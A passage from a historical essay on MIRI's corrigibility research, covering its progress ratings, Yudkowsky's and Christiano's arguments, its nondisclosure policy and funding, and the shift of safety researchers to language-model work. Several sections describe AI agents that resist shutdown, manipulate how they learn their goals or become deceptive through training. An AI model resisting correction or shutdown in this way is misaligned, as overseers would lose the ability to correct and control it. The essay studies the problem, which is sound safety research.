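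The new categories also made it harder to track progress on corrigibility. Since 2015 Soares had rated MIRI's progress in each area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) and compared the ratings with his predictions. Garrabrant took over the predictions and merged most of the work in three old areas into robust delegation. The table gives MIRI's ratings, with the predictions in brackets.

| Year | Vingean reflection | Error tolerance | Value specification | Robust delegation |
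|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 (1) | 3 (3) |
| 2016 | 4 (1) | 1 (3) | 2 (3) | 4 (3) |
| 2017 | 4 (1) | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 2018 | (2) | (2) | (1) | (2) |

MIRI based its ratings on the most important result in each area, so every year's score for robust delegation equals the highest score among the three old areas merged into it. Progress on Vingean reflection therefore hid the much poorer results in error tolerance. MIRI pointed out that the merger made its 2016 predictions look better than they were, and it still printed the old scores. But an outsider who followed only the new categories would have thought corrigibility belonged to one of MIRI's most successful areas.

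The error tolerance scores are the best contemporary measure of MIRI's disappointment. Soares expected modest progress in 2015 and again in 2016, and was wrong both times. In March 2017 he predicted only limited progress for the year. The scores cover more than corrigibility. Error tolerance also includes problems such as limiting an AI's impact, and MIRI counted part of Taylor's agenda under it.

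In 2017, however, error tolerance scored slightly higher than Soares had predicted. MIRI did not explain why, but a likely reason is Carey's paper, which it listed among that year's noteworthy work. Garrabrant expected the same score in 2018. So MIRI was not forecasting a complete halt, and its most recent evidence was that a little work on the subject could still produce a result.

### Yudkowsky: corrigibility against the grain

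Yudkowsky gave a much stronger verdict several years later. In conversations that MIRI released in November 2021 he called corrigibility "anti-natural", and he made the same argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* in June 2022. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A generally intelligent system is useful because it can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, including in situations unlike those in its training.
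2. For almost any outcome, staying switched on and keeping control of resources makes the outcome more likely.
3. The reasoning that makes the system useful will therefore also lead it to resist shutdown, and designers can't simply remove this tendency as if it were a separate part.
4. Training might add an exception for shutdown, but the exception conflicts with everything else the system has learned about reaching goals, so it will probably fail in new situations.

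He compared this to training a system on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, and then trying to make it believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training, but the false sum doesn't fit the rest of its arithmetic. He also wrote that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it.

The analogy is weaker than it appears, because skill at planning does not determine what an agent should want in the way that the rules of arithmetic determine what 222 + 222 is. An agent can in principle care about how it treats its operators as well as about the final outcome, and it would then have a reason to accept correction, one compatible with its other goals. Holtman's factory agent, which plans perfectly and still accepts the button, could not exist if corrigibility were simply a mistake in reasoning.

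But his claim was about difficulty, and the failures of the 2015 design and the gaps in Holtman's design give it considerable support, though they don't prove that every design will fail. Each time researchers added an exception for shutdown, the agent got around it through some other part of the world in the ordinary pursuit of its goal.

MIRI's own failure is also limited evidence, because it had made only a small effort. According to a summary in *AN 80: Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, Christiano thought that researchers can usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or else prove it impossible. Early failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard a problem is, unless they produce such a proof. MIRI stated the shutdown problem in 2014 and had largely stopped publishing on it by 2018,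 which was too soon to give up by Christiano's rule of thumb, though that rule is only an impression.

### Christiano: corrigibility without a formula

Christiano's view of corrigibility gave researchers a different reason to set the formal problem aside. In his June 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, he used the word for a broad willingness to help people stay informed, stay in control and correct mistakes. He imagined a system that tries at each moment to do what its overseer would want. If she wants it to switch off when she presses the button, it switches off for that reason, without needing a compensating term or a delicate balance between two utility functions.

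He then argued that such a system would tend to stay corrigible. An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals will protect those goals and pass them on to any successor. A roughly corrigible agent has an imperfect idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows that she would prefer that idea to improve, so it will help her find its errors and try to build successors that understand her better. Christiano compared this to a broad basin, where a ball released anywhere on the slopes rolls towards the bottom. If he was right, developers only needed to get a system approximately right at the start, and training under human supervision might achieve that without a formal definition.

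Unlike the 2015 agent, Christiano's agent would not give up a successor's shutdown button for a tiny saving, because it wants the button to keep working as long as its overseer does.

The argument depends on the system starting inside the basin. Taylor and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that if a system that learns what people value ever became confident of something false, its ordinary incentives to resist people would return at once. Christiano's agent could fail in a similar way if it learned a distorted version of what its overseer wanted and was sure that version was correct, because it would then see no error for her to fix.

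The essay also discussed Yudkowsky's related worry that a system might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then reinterpret what it had learned once it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a central principle simple enough for people to formalise and check. Christiano accepted the concern in principle but thought it mattered less in practice, and he didn't expect anyone to find a simple, usable specification of corrigibility. They disagreed about whether safety required a formal theory, so a better theorem about the shutdown button would not have settled the matter.

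There is little sign that Christiano persuaded MIRI. MIRI held a workshop on his research in 2017, but according to the newsletter that summarised his views, it thought aligning AI built with existing methods was probably impossible. His essay more likely influenced researchers elsewhere, who could now see corrigibility as something to train into a system. Newcomers would have thought the formal problem nearly hopeless if they accepted Yudkowsky's later argument, or unnecessary if they accepted Christiano's.

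### Reasons from before and after the grants

The next table sets these statements against Open Philanthropy's awards to MIRI.

| Date | Statement | Latest award |
|---|---|---|
| by August 2016 | MIRI: limited progress on corrigibility, which may be less tractable than expected | $500,000, at about the same time |
| April 2017 | MIRI: limited progress on error tolerance for two years, and the same expected for 2017 | $500,000 (2016) |
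| 2017, by October 10 | Taylor: the agenda's problems are very hard, and some need new concepts | probably still $500,000 |
| June 2017 | Christiano: a roughly corrigible system tends to stay corrigible | $500,000 (2016) |
| November 2018 | MIRI: Taylor's agenda is less obviously tractable than other research | $3.75 million (October 2017) |
| summer 2020 | Bensinger: the problems are not tractable enough for a heavy focus | $7.7 million (February 2020) |
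| 2021 and 2022 | Yudkowsky: corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning | $7.7 million (February 2020) |

Taylor's statement and the October 2017 award may be only weeks apart, but she had left MIRI by July, so she stopped working on the problem before the award. The statements from 2016 and 2017 deserve the most weight, because by 2018 MIRI had money and a new programme to justify, and its researchers could easily have remembered the old problems as less promising than they had seemed at the time. Yudkowsky's statements are the most explicit about corrigibility, but they are poor evidence of his reasons in 2017, since in 2016 he was still using the shutdown problem as an example of useful progress.

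Only the first of MIRI's early statements expresses doubt about corrigibility by name, and MIRI balanced it with some optimism. The early evidence therefore does not show that MIRI had firmly decided the shutdown problem was insoluble. MIRI made poor progress and planned a second attempt, but the people responsible for that attempt found other work more promising, and most of them had left before the funding arrived.

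Money may have mattered more in deciding what MIRI did next. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring a rather unusual kind of mathematician. The new directions could also use good software engineers from many backgrounds, and MIRI found hiring for this work much easier. An organisation with several million dollars to spend could expand that research quickly, but the same money would have paid for little extra work on the shutdown problem unless MIRI found somebody who wanted to do it.

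## MIRI's nondisclosure policy and the money that made it possible

MIRI started its new research in private in 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private. Nate Soares called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". A result stays inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decides to release it, usually because publication would bring a specific benefit to safety. A count of published papers will therefore exclude any corrigibility research that MIRI kept private. Soares also wrote that the policy had become workable partly because MIRI was less short of money, so more funding may have led to fewer papers.

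Soares did not say who would decide on a release. His only description of the process is in a footnote about closed research retreats, where everyone understands that ideas will not be shared outside the retreat, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. A year later MIRI (2019) described its management as flat and its researchers as free to form their own views of the problem, and noted that Soares had said something similar about nondisclosure. So individual researchers probably had considerable control over their own work.

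At the end of 2020, MIRI wrote that most of the work in its research programmes outside the 2017 project was also nondisclosed by default, and that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. It still published some agent foundations research, ran workshops for outsiders, and reported its budgets and its general impressions of how the research was going.

### Reasons and predicted costs

MIRI was in a hurry, and it adopted the policy mainly because it expected to make progress faster if its researchers did not have to explain half-formed ideas to a wide audience. Soares compared those ideas to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with discoveries about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. In this analogy, other scientists could wait for the equations. Soares also doubted that outsiders would lose much, because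 machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

He also thought that secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI worried that an idea about alignment might years later help somebody build more powerful AI. Some of them, including Soares, had noticed that they were avoiding whole areas of thought they had not yet checked for this danger. They reported that they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if somebody wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, which outsiders could not check against results.

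Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it. Soares thought MIRI should spread its discoveries as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI if they were like probability theory. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea was, so he favoured waiting to publish, possibly for a very long time.

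He expected the policy to have substantial costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as it made them.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction.

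MIRI planned to ease the recruitment problem with workshops and internships. Soares was not very worried about the loss to researchers elsewhere, and he expected MIRI to suffer the remaining drawbacks in full.

### How MIRI could afford it

Soares wrote that these costs were why MIRI had not adopted the policy for most of its research years earlier. Since then, outreach had stopped seeming like what MIRI did best, and funding seemed "like less of a bottleneck than it used to", though still something of one. On this account, money removed an obstacle to secrecy but was not a reason for it.

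MIRI's finances bear him out. The table combines the figures that MIRI published at different times, some of them estimates.

| Year | Known income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5.85 million | just under $2.1 million |
| 2018 | about $5.2 million | about $3.5 million |
| 2019 | $601,120 from the year-end fundraiser, plus grants and other gifts | about $6 million |
| 2020 | about $6.4 million by December | $7.7 million |
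| 2021 | $20.0 million in two cryptocurrency gifts, plus grants and other gifts | between $5.4 million and $7.7 million |
| 2022 | $2.5 million released from a 2021 gift, plus any new donations | $5.4 million |

The change began in 2017, when MIRI raised almost three times what it spent. MIRI (2017) announced that it wanted to hire about ten new research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, and asked donors to help pay for them. Its target for rapid growth was $1.25 million, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018), and it raised about twice that. MIRI received 66 per cent of this money in cryptocurrency. The largest gift was $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Earlier in the year an anonymous investor had given $1.01 million in Ethereum's currency, ether.

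MIRI ranked Buterin's gift third among its largest contributions, behind a grant of $1.25 million. That amount is one year's share of Open Philanthropy's 2017 award, so MIRI seems to have counted each year's share separately. If it did the same in its total for 2017, other donors provided nearly four fifths of that year's income. The money that eased MIRI's finances before the announcement therefore came mainly from private donors, many of whom had profited from cryptocurrency.

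By April 2017, MIRI had already decided to keep its new research private for most of the year. This was before the anonymous gift, the Open Philanthropy award and the year-end fundraiser, when MIRI was much poorer. It would therefore probably have kept some research secret even without the money. But the money plausibly made it possible to adopt a policy that covered most of its work and had no end date.

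MIRI also grew faster than it had planned. In 2017 it forecast a budget of $2.8 million for 2018 and $3.5 million for 2019. It reached $3.5 million a year early (MIRI, 2018), and by 2019 it was spending about $6 million. It used its unexpected 2017 income for eight expenses-paid workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, a larger internship programme, higher salaries and better offices. By the end of 2019 it had added eight research staff, and a ninth was due to arrive in February, bringing the research team to 20.

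Little of this expansion was likely to benefit corrigibility research. MIRI was also hiring for agent foundations, but "at a much slower pace", and it usually chose people it knew through forums, visits and summer programmes.

In November 2018 MIRI had reserves for about a year and a half, or roughly $7 million at its forecast 2019 budget. At the start of 2020 it had more money, between $8 million and $9.5 million, but only enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years. MIRI (2019) explained on the EA Forum that its estimate of reserves included grants it was sure or almost sure to receive, but not uncertain ones. Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million award of February 2020 was therefore probably in addition to those reserves.

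Besides Open Philanthropy's support, MIRI's income for 2020 included $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, about $1 million more than its total income, partly because it had moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI (2024) put the year's spending at $7.7 million. MIRI still held no fundraiser that winter, explaining that donors had already been generous and that it would rather make its case once it had firmer plans.

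MIRI then received more in cryptocurrency than Open Philanthropy had given it in total from 2016 to 2020. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced $15,592,829 from the anonymous investor and $4,378,159 from Buterin. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. Even with that limit, the two gifts made $6.9 million available in 2021, when MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million.

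MIRI held no fundraisers between 2019 and December 2025, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The year before, it had explained that it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. So in the last two years of the quiet period, MIRI had more money than it planned to spend on alignment research.

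### Donors who could not read the research

The first fundraiser under the policy opened within days of the announcement and brought in $946,981. That was above MIRI's lower target of $500,000, but less than half of what it had raised the year before. The next fundraiser brought in $601,120 against a target of $1 million, with no single donation above $100,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

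MIRI named nondisclosure as one of eight possible causes. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy, or that they could not compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. But MIRI did not know how much each cause mattered, and some of the others could have had a large effect. Ether was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for a better price. A handful of large donors, many of whom gave only once or occasionally, made a big difference to every fundraiser. Some supporters had stopped earning money to give away and had taken jobs at charities. In earlier years, MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, so some may already have given what they could.

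Small donors often relied on other people's judgement. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019) sent readers interested in AI safety to an annual review that compared each organisation's research with its budget. This method was of little use for MIRI because the reviewer could read almost none of its 2018 research.

The reviewer worried that donors who refuse to fund secret research put pressure on researchers to publish ideas that may be dangerous. But donors who fund it on trust can't tell whether an organisation has important secrets, has found nothing, has deceived itself or is hiding something bad. One solution would be for large donors to read the research in confidence and vouch for it to everyone else, but the reviewer had no sign that MIRI had arranged this. The reviewer had given to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018 because of the secrecy,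 and made the same decision in 2019. MIRI's large budget was a secondary reason in both years.

The reviewer who made this judgement had once been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there and still described its earlier research as groundbreaking. One person who commented on the review disliked how secrecy affected recruitment and intellectual life more widely, but was not personally worried that MIRI would abuse it.

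Small donors who wanted papers in return for their money could withdraw it, but such decisions had little influence on MIRI's budget. Fundraising fell by about $350,000 between 2018 and 2019. Two months later, Open Philanthropy raised its average support by about $2.5 million a year, so MIRI no longer needed the small donors' money enough to change course. Outsiders can't know whether any of Open Philanthropy's committee members had seen the unpublished research.

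### "Largely failed"

MIRI's reports on the secret research grew less hopeful within two years. In late 2019 Soares wrote that progress had been steady but slower than he expected. As an example of that progress, he wrote that he had noticed three seemingly unrelated problems could all be approached with order theory, the mathematics of rankings. Insights like this made him less confused, but he had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed to have spent so much time on preparation.

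In December 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's poor execution, the difficulty of the subject, or an error in the underlying theory. He also thought MIRI had been moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

Other researchers would draw different lessons from the three reasons. If the theory was wrong, they should avoid it, but if MIRI had carried out the research badly, somebody else might succeed. Because MIRI had kept the technical details private, outsiders had only Soares's brief account and could not examine the attempt for themselves. A published failure can save other people years of work, as the 2015 corrigibility paper did when it showed how utility indifference goes wrong.

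Some of the project's staff left MIRI. Others tried to rescue parts of the project, since many researchers, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, while others turned to different experiments. MIRI considered hosting several unrelated approaches, committing to a single new one, or reusing ideas from the old project in another form. It was still pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals it had seen from other groups, so it did not expect to join them.

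The large cryptocurrency gifts arrived five months after this admission. MIRI could therefore have paid to resume work on the shutdown problem in 2021, when its leaders were looking for something to do. As far as the count shows, it published no formal result on the problem in 2021 or 2022.

MIRI did continue to publish agent foundations research through all of this. In 2020 it singled out two examples:

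- **Cartesian frames**, by Scott Garrabrant, is a way of describing an agent and its surroundings without assuming a fixed boundary between them.
- **Infra-Bayesianism**, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one has considered.

In May 2021 MIRI announced another major result by Garrabrant, called *Finite Factored Sets*.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the difficulty that made Carey's faulty robot ignore shutdown orders. It might help with such a robot, but MIRI did not include corrigibility among the many applications it listed. MIRI's theorists were free to publish, but they applied infra-Bayesianism to other problems.

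### Could secrecy account for the missing papers?

MIRI had results that it did not publish. In the 2018 announcement, Soares mentioned that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, which asks how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He promised a paper "soon", then corrected himself to "eventually", because he was no longer putting much time into writing papers. The result is not among the publications that MIRI highlighted in 2019 and 2020. It belonged to agent foundations and Soares was willing to mention it, so danger was probably not the reason for the delay. A theorem about shutdown could likewise have gone unpublished without anyone deciding that it was too risky to release.

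There is no comparable hint of an unpublished result on corrigibility. Bensinger in 2020 and Yudkowsky later both wrote of a lack of progress, which suggests that MIRI had nothing important to hide. They had no obvious reason to report a false failure when they could have kept quiet about a success.

The policy would have favoured releasing such a result. A method for making an agent accept correction is closer to interval arithmetic than to probability theory, because it makes a system safer to use without making it more capable. It would also have the kind of specific safety benefit that Soares gave as the usual reason to publish. The exception would be a method that depended on MIRI's new foundations for optimisation, because describing it might have revealed them.

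The policy also cannot explain why the work stalled, since that happened more than a year before MIRI announced the policy. At most, the policy could have hidden a later recovery.

Two public papers by MIRI's research associates, who were affiliated with MIRI but not on its staff, are closely related to corrigibility. In 2019 Kosoy presented *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, in which a human adviser helps a learning agent avoid irreversible mistakes. The method does not protect against an agent that tries to stop the human from intervening, which is the central problem of corrigibility.

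Stuart Armstrong's *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, written with three researchers at DeepMind in 2020, is harder to classify. It examines how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goal, and what conditions would make that process impossible to influence. The incentive for such manipulation is very close to the one that utility indifference was meant to remove. A looser rule for the count would include the paper, which would credit MIRI with a share of at least one result from the quiet years and show that Armstrong was still publishing related work under MIRI's policy.

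Secrecy could have done more damage outside MIRI. Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and one of those outsiders, Alexander Turner, replied as TurnTrout. Turner was planning a dissertation on low-impact agents, mild optimisation and corrigibility. He thought it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

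Turner's comment is direct evidence that the policy worried somebody who intended to work on corrigibility. He continued his research anyway, and he and his colleagues released their theorem on power-seeking the following year. Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested that some duplication could be useful. He cited NASA's practice of having three teams write the same software independently, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake.

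People who had not yet entered the field had more to lose from the policy. Donald Hobson pointed out that a student who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work to see whether the subject suited her. He thought dedicated readers would study even rough notes, once MIRI was confident that they were safe to publish. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a research field, but found MIRI's decision sensible because it was aiming only at research progress. Corrigibility had so few authors that even a small loss of newcomers would have been serious. No public account identifies anyone who gave up the subject for this reason, but people who never started would be unlikely to write one.

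The policy may also have left MIRI less aware of outside work, as Soares had predicted when he listed the loss of feedback among its drawbacks. Yudkowsky's unfamiliarity with Holtman's 2019 paper is a possible example. MIRI's staff could still read public papers, but they would have had more reason to look for them if MIRI had still been publishing on the shutdown problem. Holtman would also have found it easier to find someone there to argue with.

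## The move of researchers into language-model work

While MIRI was privately looking for an alternative to gradient descent, researchers at OpenAI were measuring how well models trained with it could perform. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict the next piece of a text. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next.

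If a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its loss L depends on its number of parameters N through a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, which cancels out when one compares two models. Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. A hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about 30 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss also falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and of computing power, with an exponent of 0.050.

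These returns are slow but very regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them ending at the top of the range, although they knew that the curve must flatten before the loss reached zero. They also found that the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A developer could therefore improve a model by making it bigger, without understanding any better how it reasoned.

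Later in 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than the largest in that study. It could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. These results gave people who already expected advanced AI to come from deep learning a much better reason to think so. They did not prove that a large enough network would become generally intelligent, since the power law describes only how well models predict text.

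### What this did to theories of utility maximisers

Utility indifference adds a term to a utility function that programmers have written, but a trained network has no such function to edit. Developers choose what to reward during training, and the network may learn to pursue something else.

In a maze experiment from David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right. If training can't reliably give an agent the goal of reaching cheese, there is little reason to expect it to instil a carefully balanced compensating term.

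Some people entering the field found this kind of objection decisive. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) is an overview of the field that took about 75 hours to compile. Thomas, who wrote most of it, was then in a training programme for alignment researchers. He was about 95 per cent confident that deep learning would scale to AI with general human-level abilities. He therefore thought that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind *The Off-Switch Game*, started with the wrong problem. It describes what a machine would do if it were trying to satisfy a person, but he thought the hard part was getting a trained network to try at all. He objected similarly to Armstrong's newer research, which he thought might suit a system whose designers could explicitly select its utility function.

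The objection is a good one against the 2015 design but weaker against the shutdown problem itself, because a network that learned to pursue its own goals could still have reasons to avoid shutdown. Theorists could also adapt, as Langlois and Everitt did when they analysed how particular learning algorithms respond when somebody overrides their actions. Their analysis doesn't require anyone to write a utility function into a finished system.

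Some theorists were losing confidence in utility functions anyway. Abram Demski named "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" as a highlight of his 2020 research at MIRI. He called it a small technical point in some sense, but a sign of an important shift in recent agent foundations research.

The dates limit how much of the decline the scaling results can explain. Open Philanthropy's advisors already doubted in 2016 that MIRI's work would help if advanced AI came from deep learning within 20 years, and Taylor had stopped work on her agenda by 2017. The count of formal papers includes one from 2020 and two from 2021. If GPT-3 and the scaling laws reduced the number of papers, they most likely did so in 2022, when the count has none.

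### The new employers

Safety researchers could run experiments on language models, and new organisations soon offered to pay them to do so. The staff figures in the table are Thomas and Eli's estimates for August 2022, and they marked the Anthropic figure as uncertain.

| Organisation | Founded | Documented money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, among much else | 30 alignment researchers |
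| Anthropic | early 2021 | $704 million from investors in 2021 and 2022 | about 35 technical staff |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | about $21 million in grants in 2021 and 2022 | 12–15 researchers |
| Alignment Research Center | April 2021 | about $3.7 million in grants by the end of 2022 | 3 researchers |
| MIRI | 2000 | spending of $5.4 million in 2022 | 11 researchers |

OpenAI's alignment researchers trained models with human feedback. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and further training rewards similar answers. The researchers eventually planned to build a system safe enough to help with the rest of alignment research.

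Dario Amodei, who had guided the scaling study and advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic experimented on large models, and its first investors included people who had paid for MIRI's theoretical work. Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, led the first round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune was behind Open Philanthropy, also took part.

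Anthropic (2021) said it would spend this first $124 million on research that needed a lot of computing power. Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led a second round of $580 million in 2022, when Anthropic had around 40 people. Together, the two rounds would have covered about 130 years of MIRI's spending at its 2022 rate. But this comparison overstates the difference in money available for salaries, because Anthropic had to build expensive infrastructure and theorists need very little of it.

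Redwood Research got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which made it four grants worth $9.42 million in 2021. In 2022, Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million over 18 months. Redwood also received nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. In November 2021, Redwood listed Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano among its three board members. Both had taken part in the 2016 review of MIRI.

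In its first project, Redwood took a language model that continued stories and tried to stop it from ever describing an injury. Redwood paid people to find story openings that tricked the model, then trained it on those examples. In an online question session in October 2021, *How do we know the AMA answers are coming from real Redwood staff*, its staff said they did not expect the finished process to work on the problems they really cared about, but thought it was useful practice for more advanced methods.

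The researchers had no active plans to do much theoretical work themselves, but they planned to collaborate with theorists elsewhere. One of them would have been fairly surprised if anyone could find trustworthy techniques without more theoretical progress. This division of labour was sensible for a single organisation, but it depended on somebody else training and employing the theorists.

Unlike most researchers, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, moved away from language-model work. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. TIME reported that he joined the company in 2017 and left four years later to do theoretical research.

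Christiano's new problem was how to find out what an AI system believes. One can train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions about what the first one knows, using answers that people have checked. But the reporter may instead learn to predict what people would think, and it would then be wrong whenever they were. The problem is closely related to the 2015 paper's requirement that an agent should not deceive its programmers, although he posed it for trained networks.

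In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* offered full-time researchers $150,000 to $400,000 a year and interns $15,000 a month. The center wanted people who could design algorithms, prove theorems or make concepts precise, but did not require a background in alignment. A comparable figure for MIRI is harder to give because the available estimate presumably also covers offices and support staff. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each.

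### What happened to the original authors

The careers of the people who built corrigibility theory should show whether language-model companies hired them away. The seven works in the count from 2014 to 2017 have 15 authors in total. The next table lists where each author worked and on what. Where no employer is confirmed, it relies on the subjects of the author's papers.

| Author | Around 2018 | By 2022 |
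|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI, on new foundations for optimisation | MIRI, on new plans and on explaining why alignment is hard |
| Benja Fallenstein | contributed ideas to the same research | not confirmed |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute, on how agents learn goals | Aligned AI, a new organisation, on how systems apply their training to new situations |
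| Laurent Orseau | DeepMind | not confirmed after 2020, when he was at DeepMind |
| Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter | Australian National University, on a survey of AI safety | causal theory of agents' incentives |
| Ryan Carey | not confirmed | causal theory of agents' incentives |
| Daniel Filan | University of California, Berkeley | Berkeley, on the structure of trained networks |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley, on agents with uncertain goals | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on rewards and norms |
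| Stuart Russell | Berkeley, leading his centre | the same |
| Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley, mainly on robotics | the same |
| Mayank Daswani, Xavier O'Rourke | not confirmed | not confirmed |

By 2022, five of the 15 authors were doing other theory or strategy work, five were working on various subjects at universities, and Armstrong had started his own organisation. The work of the other four is unconfirmed. None of the 15 is known to have moved to language-model work. Hadfield-Menell came closest, since his Open Philanthropy award was for truthful and honest AI, which may well have involved language models. Even if all four unconfirmed authors had joined language-model companies, they would be a minority of the group.

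Several of them still worked on problems close to corrigibility. Everitt and Carey studied when an agent has an incentive to control something, meaning that the agent could do better by influencing it. If that something is whether somebody presses a shutdown button, this is very nearly the problem that Soares and colleagues had posed. Thomas and Eli estimated that about three people were in the group doing this research, which the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind ran jointly.

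Armstrong's new research was further from language-model work. His example was a program that learns to tell lions from huskies using photographs in which every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow. Either the animal or the background would be enough to sort these photographs, so Armstrong wanted the program to generate all the rules that fit them and then choose a safe one. The problem concerns trained systems, and he chose to start with images.

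The people who did move to language models came from the wider circle around MIRI. Two of the four advisors in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, Amodei and Christopher Olah, were at Anthropic by 2022. Buck Shlegeris, who helped lead Redwood, had previously worked at MIRI. None of the three had written any of the formal corrigibility papers in the count, so their moves can't have ended their own research on the subject. The moves may have mattered more as examples to people choosing what to work on.

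### The people who never started

With 15 authors, most of whom wrote one paper on the subject, the field needed a steady supply of newcomers. By August 2022, newcomers had many more places to work outside theory. Thomas and Eli's estimates add up to about 110 people at five organisations that worked mainly on language models: OpenAI's alignment teams, Anthropic, Redwood, Conjecture and Ought. Nearly 70 of them were at Anthropic, Redwood and Conjecture, which were all less than two years old. In the same overview, Thomas and Eli estimate that 24 to 29 people worked at MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and three smaller theory groups.

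These numbers are rough and leave out most academics. They probably overstate the amount of theory, because MIRI's 11 researchers included Evan Hubinger, who studied how training might produce deceptive systems. His largest project in 2020 compared 11 proposals for making AI safe if developers built it with existing methods.

Hubinger also mentored two newcomers that year, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. Xu wrote about whether gradient descent produces deceptive systems, and by early 2022 he was one of the two researchers at the Alignment Research Center. Shimi went to Conjecture, where he studied how to do alignment research. So MIRI was still bringing people into the field, but these two came in through a mentor who worked on machine learning. MIRI also often directed researchers and engineers to Redwood if they did not fit its own, more unusual research.

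Thomas's account is useful because he had studied the alternatives and wrote down his reasons. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that mathematical work such as decision theory would help to align advanced AI. He gave similar odds that infra-Bayesianism would connect with deep learning in time, based on a median forecast of about ten years until human-level AI, and said he would be much more optimistic with more time. But he called MIRI's research on agency wonderful, and his own mentor, John Wentworth, was a theorist.

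Eli expected human-level AI much later, with a median estimate of 25 to 30 years, but he was sceptical of the decision theory for similar reasons. Expecting human-level AI soon was therefore not the only reason to doubt that work.

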